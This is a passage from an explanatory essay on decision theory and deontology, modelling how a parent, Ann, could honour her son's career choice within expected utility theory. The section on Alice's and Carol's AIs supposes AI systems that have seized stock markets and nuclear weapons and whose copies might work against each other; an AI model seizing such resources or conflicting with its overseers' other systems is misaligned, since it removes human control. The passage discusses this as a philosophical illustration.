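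Schwarz suggests a repair that begins with a person who cares only about money. For her, all the lotteries make sense, and a money pump causes a real loss. She can satisfy every axiom without maximising expected dollars, for example by ranking gambles by the expected square root of her wealth. So Schwarz assumes only that she prefers more money to less, not that she values every dollar equally. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, they give her a utility function for money, which he tentatively takes to measure how much she wants it. Exploitation arguments then give her a reason to maximise expected utility.

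The last step is to suppose that one rule connects everyone's beliefs and desires to their choices. This rule has to agree with expected utility theory about people who care only about money, and expected utility theory is plausibly the simplest rule that does. This would give Ann a reason to follow expected utility theory too, without appealing to impossible lotteries. But the argument works only if she accepts that the same rule applies to money and to respect, and someone who regards respect as a constraint is unlikely to accept that.

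### Ranking only what is possible

The theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker avoids these lotteries by having the agent rank propositions instead, such as "I leave the choice to Ben" or "Ben becomes a musician". It requires preferences only about what she considers possible. If she can rank two propositions A and B, she can generally also rank "A or B", "A and B" and "not A".

The value of a proposition depends on the different ways in which it might be true. If A and B can't both be true, then

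V(A or B) = [P(A) · V(A) + P(B) · V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)],

where V is the agent's utility and P is her probability. Suppose Ann thinks there is an even chance that she will leave the choice to Ben, and believes as before that he would choose medicine with probability 0.9. The probability that she leaves it to him and he becomes a doctor is 0.45, and the probability that she leaves it to him and he becomes a musician is 0.05. So the value of leaving the choice to him is

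(0.45 × 13 + 0.05 × 7) / 0.5 = 12.4,

the same as before. We did not have to consider an urn that gives out free choices.

The main axiom is averaging. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, states it for two incompatible propositions: if the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks between them. Another axiom, impartiality, helps extract probabilities from preferences. Suppose Ann ranks A and B equally, and C is worse than both and incompatible with them. If A is more probable than B, she prefers "A or C" to "B or C", because C makes up a smaller share of the first. If she ranks "A or C" and "B or C" equally, A and B must be equally probable. Impartiality requires this test to give the same answer whichever C we use.

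The theory also makes it less important to decide how much an outcome should include, because end results and full histories are propositions at two levels of detail in a single ranking. Abram Demski points out in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that the agent never has to evaluate a complete world. Bolker's axioms imply that there are no complete descriptions, since we can always add more detail to a proposition. Ann can value "Ben becomes a doctor" without saying how it happens. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that a doctor's career would be his own choice, the proposition's value is 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 10 = 11.8. When she learns more, she can evaluate a more specific one.

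This does not answer the charge that the theory is empty, because an agent could still care only about the proposition that she behaves exactly as she does. We still need to know which features of the world Ann cares about.

### Beliefs and desires that preferences can't separate

The theory gives up some of the precision of the VNM theorem. A VNM utility function is unique up to a change of zero and unit. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, we can also replace V with

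V′ = (a·V + b) / (c·V + d), where a·d is greater than b·c,

as long as we adjust the probabilities to match. To see how this affects Ann, we can subtract 4 from her utilities and divide by 3, so that 13, 10 and 7 become 3, 2 and 1. Suppose she thinks that she is as likely to impose medicine as to leave the choice to Ben, and that he is equally likely to choose either career. The table compares these numbers with a quite different set.

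| What happens | Probability | Utility | Other probability | Other utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben chooses medicine | 1/4 | 3 | 3/8 | 4 |
| Ben chooses music | 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Ann imposes medicine | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 3 |

Leaving the choice to Ben has a utility of (1/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 1) / (1/2) = 2 on the first set of numbers and (3/8 × 4 + 1/8 × 0) / (1/2) = 3 on the second. On both sets, this equals the utility of imposing medicine. The two sets also give the same ranking of every other combination of the rows, because the second utility is always 6 − 6/V, where V is the first utility, and this rises with V.

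But Ann's beliefs and values differ between the two sets of numbers. On the first, she thinks Ben is as likely to choose music as medicine, and chosen music is as far below imposed medicine as chosen medicine is above it. On the second, she thinks he has a 3/4 chance of choosing medicine, but chosen music is three times as far below imposed medicine as chosen medicine is above it. We can't tell from her preferences alone whether she hesitates to let him choose because she thinks he may well pick music or because she would hate it if he did.

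Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, regard this failure to separate beliefs from desires as a serious weakness. One remedy is to assume that V has no upper or lower limit, which they find artificial. Joyce instead starts with both the agent's preferences and her judgments about which propositions are more likely. Mongin and Baccelli object that this departs from the tradition of deriving probabilities from preferences alone.

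The objection has less force when we compare the theory with von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which also takes the probabilities as given. Knowing that Ann thinks Ben is equally likely to choose either career rules out the second set of numbers, and her utilities are again unique up to a change of zero and unit. The loss is greater compared with Savage's theory, which derives unique probabilities from preferences, but only by requiring preferences about impossible acts.

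Mongin and Baccelli also criticise the theory because it excludes propositions with zero probability. If Ann is certain that Ben will choose medicine, she can no longer rank "Ben becomes a musician by his own choice". She can still rank "I would have paid for music", which may well be true of her, so she can value having left him the option. But if she is also certain that she would never impose medicine on him, she can't rank "I impose medicine" either, and the theory can't represent her as preferring to let him choose.

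## Whose interference counts

So far, the only freedom included in Ann's utilities has been Ben's, but other people's freedom presumably matters too. Suppose that five of her neighbours each plan to force a child into a career. If Ann imposes medicine on Ben, he will be so visibly miserable that all five will change their minds. Nothing else would stop them, so if she lets him choose, all five will go ahead. An agent who thinks "interference is bad", and wants as little of it as possible, will impose medicine, because one interference is fewer than five, whereas an agent who thinks "I must not interfere" will leave the choice to Ben.

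Philip Pettit draws this distinction for values in general. We promote a value by acting so that the world contains as much of it as possible, and honour it by acting in keeping with it ourselves, even when this leaves less of it in the world. A pacifist who refuses to fight honours peace, while someone who fights a short war to prevent a long one promotes it. Pettit thinks we should promote values, and he treats non-domination as a goal for the state rather than a constraint on it.

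Rating histories by how much interference they contain is a way of promoting freedom. Cote constructs a measure of how badly a state fails to respect people's rights, which we could use to compare how safe liberty is in Canada and in France. But however good the measure, an agent who minimises violations by that measure will violate one person's rights to protect those of five others. Nozick called this kind of theory a "utilitarianism of rights". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* still classes such theories as consequentialist, because they judge acts by how much good they produce and merely add respect for rights to the list of goods.

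### The paradox of deontology

Most people would think it wrong for Ann to sacrifice Ben's freedom to protect the neighbours' children. Deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, usually agree. In *Paradox of Deontology*, Hurley (2013) describes the general pattern, in which someone could injure or lie to one person and so prevent two other people from each doing the same to somebody else. Intuitively, she is still obliged not to.

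Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, calls a rule of this kind an agent-centred restriction. Roughly, it is a rule that is at least sometimes wrong to break even when breaking it would minimise violations of the same rule and have no other morally relevant effects. Philosophers call the difficulty of justifying such rules the paradox of deontology. Saying that interference is terrible doesn't help justify the rule, because the worse interference is, the more reason Ann has to prevent five cases of it.

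Philippa Foot tried to dissolve the paradox, which she thought arises from the idea that nobody should ever prefer the worse of two states of affairs. In her view, we compare states of affairs when deciding how to help people, and justice limits where we can do this. If justice forbids Ann to override Ben, it makes no clear sense to call the history in which she does so "better" than the one in which her neighbours interfere. So Ann doesn't choose a worse history by leaving the choice to Ben. But if Foot is right, Ann has no VNM utility function, since completeness requires her to rank the two histories.

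Scheffler is not convinced, because people who face a conflict between someone's rights and the general welfare often say that violating the right would produce better results, and we understand them. The paradox also arises without any ranking of states of affairs, as long as interference is objectionable and less of it will occur if Ann interferes. And if consequentialists were talking nonsense, it would be hard to explain why their view troubles so many people who reject it.

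Scheffler traces the trouble to what he calls maximising rationality. If you accept that a goal is desirable, and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, it is rational, other things being equal, to take the better option. We reason this way all the time, and not only in ethics. Scheffler thinks a fully satisfying defence of restrictions would either reconcile them with this kind of rationality or show that it has limits and that restrictions express another kind we also recognise.

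### Ben's status and Ann's responsibility

Frances Kamm defends constraints by appealing to the status of the people they protect. If Ann were permitted to override Ben to protect five children from being overridden by their parents, then everyone would be someone whom others may override for that purpose. If she is not permitted to, everyone is more inviolable, including the five children. Their parents wrong them but don't lower their status, because status depends on what others are permitted to do to a person, not on what they actually do. So Ann can't raise anyone's status by interfering with Ben.

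Critics reply that our status may depend on more than inviolability. If Ann had to protect the five children even at Ben's expense, the children would count for more in another way, because she would not be permitted to ignore them. *Personal Sovereignty and Our Moral Rights to Non-Interference* (2015) defends the appeal to inviolability specifically for rights against interference.

It is hard to see how Ann could give inviolability any weight in a utility function. If Kamm is right, people are equally inviolable in every history, whatever Ann and her neighbours do, so inviolability can't make one history better than another. It might explain why Ann should honour Ben's freedom, but her utility function would have to include something else.

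Other philosophers appeal to the agent's position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. A bystander has no good reason to prefer two broken promises to one. But Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he has reason to prefer the history in which he keeps his. His reason is agent-relative, because stating it involves referring to Abe himself. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, use this idea to distinguish agent-relative deontology from simple consequentialism, which is agent-neutral. Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, bases the agent's reason on her relation to her would-be victims, so the explanation involves Ben as well as Ann.

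### Counting only Ann's interferences

Agent-relative reasons might reconcile constraints with maximising, if what Ann maximises concerns her own conduct. Let N(h) be the number of interferences in a history h, and n(h) the number that Ann commits. For simplicity, we ignore how much she cares about careers.

| Ann's act | Interferences by Ann | Interferences by neighbours | Utility if u = −N | Utility if u = −n |
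|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impose medicine on Ben | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave the choice to Ben | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 |

Ann promotes freedom and imposes medicine if her utility function is u = −N, but leaves the choice to Ben if it is u = −n. Both are legitimate VNM utility functions because a full history includes who interferes with whom.

However, u = −n makes Ann indifferent to what her neighbours do. If she could talk them out of their plans over a cup of tea, she would have no reason to bother. She can fix this by giving other people's interferences some weight and her own much more:

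u(h) = −10·n(h) − (N(h) − n(h)).

Imposing medicine is now worth −10 and leaving the choice to Ben is worth −5. If talking to the neighbours would also work, doing that and then letting Ben choose is worth 0. So Ann promotes freedom by acceptable means and refuses to override Ben for the sake of five others.

She would still override him to prevent eleven interferences, and a larger weight would only raise the threshold. Someone who thinks no number is enough needs something stronger. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes how an absolute ban on lying might be represented as an infinite disvalue that each agent attaches to her own lies. A VNM utility function can't include an infinite disvalue, because all its values are finite.

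### One interference now or five later

Suppose that Ann will also control the money for Ben's five younger cousins, who will choose their careers one at a time over the next five years. She has good reason to expect that she will give in to temptation and impose a medical career on each of them. But if she imposes one on Ben this year, seeing how unhappy he is will stop her from doing the same to his cousins.

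If u = −n, imposing medicine on Ben has a utility of −1 and letting him choose has a utility of −5. With a weight of 10, the utilities are −10 and −50. In both cases Ann overrides Ben to reduce her own total interference. She is now minimising her own interference instead of everyone's, and Ben may feel that she is using him in much the same way as before.

To avoid this, her function has to refer to the time at which she acts. Let nₜ(h) be the number of interferences that Ann commits at time t, when she is making the choice, and let

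uₜ(h) = −10·nₜ(h) − (N(h) − nₜ(h)).

Her later interferences now count only as much as other people's. The table shows how she ranks the two histories in different years.

| When Ann ranks them | She overrides Ben this year and nobody later | She lets Ben choose and overrides one cousin in each of the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | −1 | −5 |
| This year | −10 | −5 |
| Next year | −1 | −14 |

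This year she lets Ben choose, as someone who honours his freedom would. But last year she preferred to override him this year, and next year she will wish that she had. If someone had offered last year to guarantee that she would override him, she might have paid £1 for the guarantee and then another £1 this year to cancel it. She would have spent £2, and Ben would have chosen just as he would have if she had paid nothing.

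Ann has a partial defence. An arrangement that puts Ben in medicine whatever he decides already interferes with his choice, so by signing it last year she would have been interfering then, and she would have refused. Still, she would have spent last year hoping to do something she refuses to do when the time comes. If she judged whole plans, as Garrabrant's couple do, and kept to the plan that looked best last year, she would override Ben.

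Deontologists disagree about cases like this. *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations* argues that you have a duty to violate a few rights now if that is the only way to stop yourself from violating a larger number of equally or more stringent ones later. The argument appeals to widely accepted requirements of consistency in choice, which would count against Ann's changing preferences. An opponent could reply that Ann should not treat her future conduct as outside her control, because nothing forces her to override the cousins and next year's function will also rule it out.

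The VNM axioms don't settle this, since they concern an agent's preferences at a single time. Ann's preferences satisfy all four axioms in each year, but no single utility function represents them in every year. Representing her as honouring Ben's freedom therefore requires a separate utility function for each time she has to choose.

### Consequentialising

Moral philosophers call what Ann is doing consequentialising. To consequentialise a moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes on which the acts with the best outcomes are exactly, or almost exactly, the acts that the theory permits. James Dreier's method applies redescription to ethics by building into the outcomes whatever features of acts matter in the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the theory that an act is right if it accords with God's will, and that God wants us to keep the Ten Commandments.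 We can get the same verdicts by ranking outcomes in which the agent keeps the commandments above those in which she doesn't. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Consequentialism*, Dreier argued in 1993 that outcomes should be centred on an agent and a time, as Ann's are.

People have different reasons for consequentialising. Douglas Portmore wants to keep what he finds compelling in consequentialism without accepting the conclusions that put people off utilitarianism. He suggests that it is always permissible to bring about the outcome you have most reason to prefer. Ann could then leave the choice to Ben if she has more reason to want to avoid overriding him than to want her neighbours to avoid overriding their children. Dreier thinks that a theory and its consequentialised version differ only in wording, like a temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar consequentialises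 to apply decision theory to deontological constraints when an agent lacks information.

Ann needs only Lazar's modest aim, because she just wants a utility function that fits her preferences. Portmore needs more, since he also wants the ranking to explain why acts are right or wrong. W. D. Ross objected long ago that this gets the explanation backwards, because breaking promises is bad only if it is wrong. The method also isn't unique to consequentialism, since we could "Kantianise" utilitarianism by saying that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. This is the emptiness charge again, applied to moral theories instead of behaviour.

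Christopher Howard supports the point about explanation with a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The reason not to kill the sixth person seems to be that person's value. A preference for not being the killer yourself looks self-indulgent by comparison. Emet, in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, similarly argues that restrictions don't fit the view that reasons for action derive from the value of outcomes.

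Portmore replies that your reason for preferring not to kill may derive from the victim's value. On this view, Ben's value gives Ann a reason to prefer that she not override him, and this preference gives her a reason to let him choose. The reply is coherent, though the appeal to her preference seems to add little. The dispute is about why Ann should have the preferences that her function represents, and it gives her no reason to change the numbers the function assigns.

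### Which theories resist

Brown (2011) argues in *Consequentialize This* that some theories can't be put in this form at all. He treats outcomes as whole possible worlds and writes Rᵢ(A) for the worlds in a set A that a theory permits agent i to choose. He calls a theory consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds such that the theory always permits every agent to choose the best available worlds and no others. He proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions.

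- Agent neutrality: Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A) for any agents i and j.
- No moral dilemmas: Rᵢ(A) is never empty, so there is always something the agent may do.
- Dominance: if x and y are available in both A and B, and x is right and y is wrong in A, then y is wrong in B.

A constraint against interfering violates agent neutrality. Suppose the only possibilities are a world in which Ann interferes once and a world in which her brother does. Under the constraint, Ann must choose the world in which her brother interferes, and he must choose the world in which she does.

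One might reply that they have the same goal, to respect freedom oneself, just as two runners both want to win. Brown represents this idea by ranking pairs, each consisting of a world and a person. Ann should then choose the world that ranks highest when paired with her. But she never chooses between a pair that includes her and one that includes her brother, so we can change how those two compare without affecting what anyone should do. If one ranking fits the constraint, many others do too, and Brown's definition requires exactly one. He concludes that such theories give each of us a different thing to maximise, rather than a single thing that we should all maximise.

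Nathan Robert Howard disagrees in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* (2022), arguing that even agent-neutral consequentialism is consistent with constraints if we assess outcomes from a first-person perspective. Brown also admits that he may have been too strict in assuming that anyone could face a choice between any worlds. If we consider only choices that people could actually face, perhaps no world open to Ann is ever open to her brother, and agent neutrality would then exclude nothing.

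This dispute matters less for Ann's utility function, which has to represent only her preferences. Brown's proof uses agent neutrality only to extend one person's ranking to everybody else. The other two conditions are enough to give Ann her own ranking. In this ranking, x is at least as high as y if she may choose x from {x, y}. Since there are no dilemmas, she may always choose at least one of the two, so the ranking is complete.

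To show that the ranking is transitive, suppose that x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, but x does not rank at least as high as z. Then only z is right in {x, z}, and by dominance x is wrong in {x, y, z}. If y were right in {x, y, z}, dominance would make x wrong in {x, y}, which contradicts our assumption, so y is wrong there too. By the same reasoning, z is wrong. All three options are then wrong, so Ann faces a dilemma, but we have assumed that there are no dilemmas.

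So a ranking can represent a constraint on Ann's own conduct at a given time, but it can't represent some other views about freedom. Suppose she believes that overriding someone is always wrong, and every option open to her overrides either Ben or his sister. She may think that whatever she does will be wrong. A complete and transitive ranking can't express this, because at least one of her options has to rank highest. Martin Peterson has suggested a circular ranking, in which every option has another ranked above it, but the VNM axioms don't allow one.

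Views on which we need only do fairly well violate dominance. Brown's example concerns well-being, but his numbers also work for Ben's options. Suppose Ann thinks a trust is acceptable if it covers at least 80% as many courses as any other trust she could set up.

| Trusts available | Smallest acceptable number of courses | Acceptable trusts |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 80 or 120 courses | 96 | 100 and 120 |
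| 100, 80 or 60 courses | 80 | 100 and 80 |

In the top row, the trust with 100 courses is acceptable and the one with 80 is not. In the bottom row, both are acceptable. No single ranking of the trusts fits both rows, because Ann's standard is menu-dependent.

### Alice's and Carol's AIs

Brown asks whether agent-relative constraints count as consequentialist. Fallenstein, who otherwise lets people care about anything they like, objects to agent-relative preferences for a different reason. Fallenstein thinks that which way to steer the world should depend only on features of the world, not on which agent is steering.

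Fallenstein imagines two AIs, Alice's and Carol's, with the same stated preferences and the same beliefs. Alice's AI has taken over the stock markets, while Carol's has seized the world's nuclear weapons and guards them well. Neither wants to blow up the Earth, but only Carol's AI could. If each AI cares whether it could have blown up the Earth, they have a conflict of interest despite their matching preferences.

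Qiaochu Yuan, a commenter, was not persuaded that the two AIs were steering in different directions, since they might just make different decisions for strategic reasons. Fallenstein answered with a more detailed version in which each AI wants, above all, the Earth to survive. Its second priority is to make as many paperclips as possible if it can blow up the Earth within the next month, and as many staples as possible if it can't. If an accident destroys Alice's AI two months later, the world fills with paperclips, and if it destroys Carol's AI instead, the world fills with staples, unless the two AIs had agreed to carry on each other's work. Fallenstein thought that agents steering in the same direction would get the same payoff from any combination of strategies, so strategy alone would not set them against each other.

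Yuan then objected that there is a reasonable sense in which two AIs running identical algorithms steer in the same direction, even if each is trying to seize all the planet's resources. If we reject that sense because "I" refers to a different AI in each case, Alice's and Carol's AIs never had the same preferences. If we instead replace "I" with "an AI running this algorithm", they should act as one agent. The table compares these two readings of "I" with one that uses a name.

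| The AI wants paperclips, not staples, if… | Alice's AI wants | Carol's AI wants |
|---|---|---|
| "I could blow up the Earth" | Staples | Paperclips |
| "An AI running this algorithm could blow up the Earth" | Paperclips | Paperclips |
| "Alice's AI could blow up the Earth" | Staples | Staples |

Fallenstein agreed that the most obvious version of the preference refers to whichever agent holds it. But a rule like "paperclips if I am Carol's AI, staples if I am Alice's" gives each agent a different direction. Fallenstein conceded that the meaning of "same direction" is only a question of definition, but thought the restriction had real consequences. Anyone who accepts it has to restate her preferences without "I" and then decide whether she still agrees with them.

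The restatement changes respect a great deal, because the restriction turns honouring into promoting. Fallenstein says that someone who doesn't want an AI to plan out her life should want all AIs to refrain, not just whichever one is acting on her wishes. An AI that had this preference about everyone's lives would plan one person's life in detail to stop five other AIs from planning five other lives.

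Ann could try to avoid this problem by using her name. "Ann interferes as little as possible" describes a feature of the world, and her brother could share this goal. But if he did, he would be willing to force five children into careers to stop Ann from overriding Ben, and that would not respect anyone's freedom. To honour freedom, he needs a function that counts his own interferences.

The VNM axioms allow this, because each axiom concerns the preferences of one agent. Ann can give extra weight to her interferences and her brother can give extra weight to his, and both can satisfy all four axioms even though each would rather the other interfered. This could be a serious drawback for someone building many copies of an AI, since the copies might work against one another. Such conflicting preferences are much less strange among people. Dreier points out that two parents may each reasonably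 prefer the safety of their own children, and nobody thinks either parent has inconsistent preferences.

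## Constraints when interference is only probable

Ann can include Ben's freedom in a VNM utility function, but whatever number she gives it, she will override him if the expected gain is large enough. Suppose her utility for medicine is 6 higher than her utility for music, and she adds w if Ben's own choice settles his career. She then imposes medicine whenever doing so would raise its probability by more than w/6. In her original utilities w is 3, so she imposes medicine whenever p, the chance that he would pick it, is below 0.5. A w above 6 protects his choice between these two careers, but may not be enough if he considers poker.

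Someone who regards respect as a strict constraint would reject any such trade-off. Using full histories as outcomes doesn't help, because the axioms require Ann to trade the things she values against one another however detailed the outcomes are.

These trade-offs are hardest to avoid when an act might interfere with someone but probably won't. Seth Lazar complains in *Duty and Doubt* that deontologists have neglected uncertainty, although almost all real moral reasoning involves it.

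### An absolute constraint breaks continuity

Suppose Ann accepts an absolute constraint against interfering with other people's choices. She has signed a form that funds whichever course Ben picks, and she must get it to the college. Posting it would give her a free afternoon. But if the form is lost in the post, the college will enrol Ben in medicine whatever he has decided, and posting it will have interfered with his choice. There are three possible outcomes.

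- A: the letter arrives, Ben's choice takes effect, and Ann has a free afternoon.
- B: Ann delivers the form by hand. Ben's choice takes effect, but she loses her afternoon.
- C: the letter goes missing, and Ben studies medicine regardless.

Ann ranks A above B and B above C. Continuity then requires her to prefer some mixture of A and C to B, so she should use the post if it is reliable enough. If she follows an absolute constraint, she won't use it even if only one letter in a billion goes missing. She then prefers no mixture of A and C to B, which violates continuity.

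Finite utilities can't reproduce this pattern. If u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0 and u(C) = −K, posting a letter that has a chance r of going missing is worth

(1 − r) − r·K,

which is above zero whenever r is less than 1/(K + 1). Raising K from 99 to 999,999 lowers the risk that Ann will accept from 1% to one in a million, but no finite K lowers it to zero.

Making K infinite creates a different problem. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor choosing between three drugs for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but the first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second a 1% chance, and the third almost none. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so all three drugs have the same expected utility and the doctor may choose any of them. Ann would likewise have no reason to prefer registered post to a forgetful neighbour.

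### Ranking values in strict order

Lexicographic expected utility theory avoids this by giving each outcome a list of numbers instead of one. We compare two lists the way we alphabetize words, looking at the second entry only if the first entries are the same. The expected utility of an act is also a list, and each entry is the probability-weighted average of the corresponding entries for the act's possible outcomes.

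Let Ann's first number be −1 if she interferes and 0 if she doesn't, and let her second be 10 for medicine and 4 for music.

| Ann's act | Expected first number | Expected second number |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the choice to Ben | 0 | 4 + 6p |
| Impose medicine | −1 | 10 |
| Draw from the urn | −1 | 9.4 |

Ann leaves the choice to Ben even if p is 0.01, because 0 is greater than −1. Her preference for doctors matters only when the first numbers are equal, as they are for imposing medicine and for the urn. The theory also gives the right answer about the drugs. Suppose the first number is −1 for a death. The drugs then have expected first numbers of −0.2, −0.01 and almost zero, so the doctor should choose the third.

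The mathematician Melvin Hausner studied utilities of this kind in 1954 and showed that preferences satisfying the other three axioms but not continuity can still be represented by lists of numbers. Independence holds because mixing two acts with the same third lottery shrinks the difference between them by the same proportion in every entry, so the first entry that differs still favours the same act. In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson (2024) notes that satisfying every axiom except continuity is a theoretical advantage of using these utilities to model caution about catastrophes, though he criticises the model on other grounds.

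So someone who believes in an absolute constraint has to give up only one axiom, continuity, which is arguably the least important. Fallenstein, who otherwise defends the axioms, does not think a coherent agent must satisfy it.

### When almost every act is risky

A strict order is problematic because lower-ranked values almost never affect the choice. If Ann drives to the college to deliver the form, she might hit a cyclist and interfere with his plans far more than a lost letter would interfere with Ben's. The lexicographic rule requires her to compare the risk of hitting a cyclist with the risk of losing a letter, and to choose the act with the lower total risk. Her free afternoon counts only if the two risks are exactly equal.

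The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this result implausibly fanatical, because an agent would have to minimise the probability of breaking a constraint whatever the consequences. Yet driving a friend to the airport is surely permissible, even though it carries some risk of killing a pedestrian.

Fallenstein explains why exact ties are so rare. The lotteries over three outcomes form a triangle, with one outcome at each corner. Those with the same chance of outcome C lie on a line, which has no area. With more outcomes, the lotteries that tie with a given one still have one dimension fewer than the space of all lotteries. An ideal reasoner with finitely many options is therefore very unlikely to find two that tie exactly.

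Real people do find ties, because their estimates are rough. But Fallenstein argues that someone who cares above all about avoiding C should then work on better estimates instead of turning to her second value. If Ann thinks two postboxes are equally safe, she should look up how often each one gets vandalised before considering which is nearer. Fallenstein doesn't call such preferences incoherent, but thinks an agent who has them cares so little about everything else that we can probably ignore her other values.

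Cote adds that a ban on risk would make rights nearly useless. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, and people defending themselves may accidentally use too much force. A state that must never risk violating anyone's rights would have to close its courts, so nobody could enforce any right. Nozick accepted that we may punish people using an imperfect procedure if it is fair and the most reliable one available. Cote thinks this concession undermines absolutism because the usual grounds for constraints, such as respect for persons, don't seem to distinguish risk from certainty. If other considerations can justify risking a violation, strong enough ones should justify committing one.

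His alternative is to accept a price. He values an act at

Σ P(s) · [W(s) − γ·D(s)],

where P(s) is the probability of a state of the world s, W measures how good the result of the act would be in that state, D measures how badly it would disrespect people's rights, and γ is the weight of respect. This satisfies the axioms. Cote admits that any exact value for γ will be somewhat arbitrary, but points out that egalitarians who weigh the interests of the worse off against those of the better off have the same problem.

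### Taking the safe option when there is one

An absolutist might try a weaker rule. If some option guarantees that Ben's choice will take effect, Ann must choose such an option. If no option does, she may consider other things too. This rule doesn't require her to spend her life minimising risks she can't remove.

Cote shows that a rule of this kind can violate independence as well as continuity. Suppose there is an even chance that Ann made a mistake on an earlier form, and if she did, Ben will end up in medicine whatever she does now. Neither posting the new form nor delivering it guarantees that his choice will take effect, so the rule lets her post it and enjoy her afternoon. But if she had certainly made no mistake, delivering the form would guarantee that his choice took effect, ignoring the risk from cyclists, and the rule would require her to deliver it. The possible mistake affects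 both options equally, so by independence it should make no difference.

The rule can also lead her to waste money. Suppose she can deliver the form today and get a £5 discount, or wait until Friday. On Friday she will know whether she made the mistake, and the college will start accepting forms by post. She would rather have a free afternoon than £5, so she waits. On Friday she learns that the earlier form was correct. The rule then requires her to deliver the new one by hand, so she loses both the discount and the afternoon. If she had foreseen this, she could have delivered the form at once. But Cote points out that people who plan around their future choices in this way do badly in other cases, and will sometimes pay to avoid free information.

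### A limit on risk

Perhaps Ann should avoid only acts with a substantial risk of interference, say 5% or more. Most everyday acts would then be permissible. It is hard to justify choosing 5% over 4% or 6%, but laws and safety standards need thresholds like this too.

A fixed limit on risk also differs from expected utility maximisation because it doesn't rise with the benefit. If C is 19 times as far below B as A is above it, an expected utility maximiser accepts up to a 5% risk of C to get A. If A's advantage over B doubles, she accepts a risk of up to 2/21, or about 9.5%. Someone with a fixed 5% limit refuses a 6% risk whatever the benefit.

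However, a fixed limit conflicts with independence. Suppose a courier has a 6% chance of losing the form. The limit forbids Ann from using him, so she prefers to deliver the form herself. But she could toss a coin, use the courier if it lands heads, and deliver the form herself if it lands tails. The overall risk is then only 3%, which is within the limit, so she may prefer this plan because it could give her a free afternoon. By independence, if delivering the form herself is better than using the courier, it is also better than an even chance of the two. If the coin lands heads, she also faces the 6% risk that the limit forbids.

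Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a better-known objection. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each skier only by shooting him. Your moral theory allows you to kill someone who is deliberately trying to kill others, but absolutely forbids you to kill someone who endangers them by accident. You aren't sure which these skiers are. If each has a chance p of being innocent, and the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one is innocent is

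1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p².

With p = 0.04, this is 0.0784. If the limit is 5%, you may shoot either skier, but you may not shoot both.

We might reply that the limit applies to each act separately, so you may shoot one skier and then the other. But suppose you have only one bullet and can hit both skiers with it. This single act has a 7.84% risk, so you may not perform it. It seems absurd that killing the same two people could be permissible with two bullets and wrong with one.

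Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend the limit by applying it to each potential victim separately. On this view, a constraint rests on what each person may object to. Neither skier faces more than a 4% risk of being wrongly killed, so you may shoot both, with one bullet or two. Similarly, if Ann has to send one form for Ben and another for his sister, each with a 4% chance of going missing, she may post both.

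Michael Huemer pointed out two difficulties with this reply. First, the same problem returns when one person faces several risks. If Ben needs two forms and each has a 4% chance of going missing, his own risk is 7.84%. Second, the view allows Ann to expose a thousand students to a 4% risk each, even though about forty will probably lose their choice, but she may not expose a single student to a 6% risk.

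Combining a person's risks over a longer period makes the rule too strict. If Ann does something each week that has a 0.1% chance of interfering with Ben, the combined chance passes 5% in the fifty-second week. She would then have to stop, although that week's act is no more dangerous than the others.

### Ignoring small risks

Chad Lee-Stronach proposed in 2018 that we keep the lexicographic order but ignore very small probabilities. Martin Smith builds this into the theory by removing every outcome whose probability is below some limit, adjusting the other probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then comparing the lists. We may then drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend if the chance of a fatal accident is below the limit, even though no number of headaches could outweigh a death.

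Whether we may ignore a small risk depends on how we divide up the outcomes. In Smith's example, ten of the ten million pills in a pile are poisonous, the rest are painkillers, and we ignore any risk below one in five million. If we count picking each poisonous pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in ten million, so we ignore them all. If we count picking any poisonous pill as a single outcome, its chance is one in a million, so we can't ignore it. Barrington (2022) likewise argues in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities makes it much harder to choose rationally.

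Smith's solution is to ignore outcomes that would be abnormal, rather than those that are improbable. Picking a poisonous pill is no more abnormal than picking any other pill in the pile, so we can't ignore it. A fatal accident on a short and careful drive would be abnormal, so we may ignore it. On this view, if two outcomes would each be abnormal, it would also be abnormal for at least one of them to happen. So if Ann may ignore the risk to Ben's form and the risk to his sister's, she may also ignore the risk that at least one of the forms goes missing.

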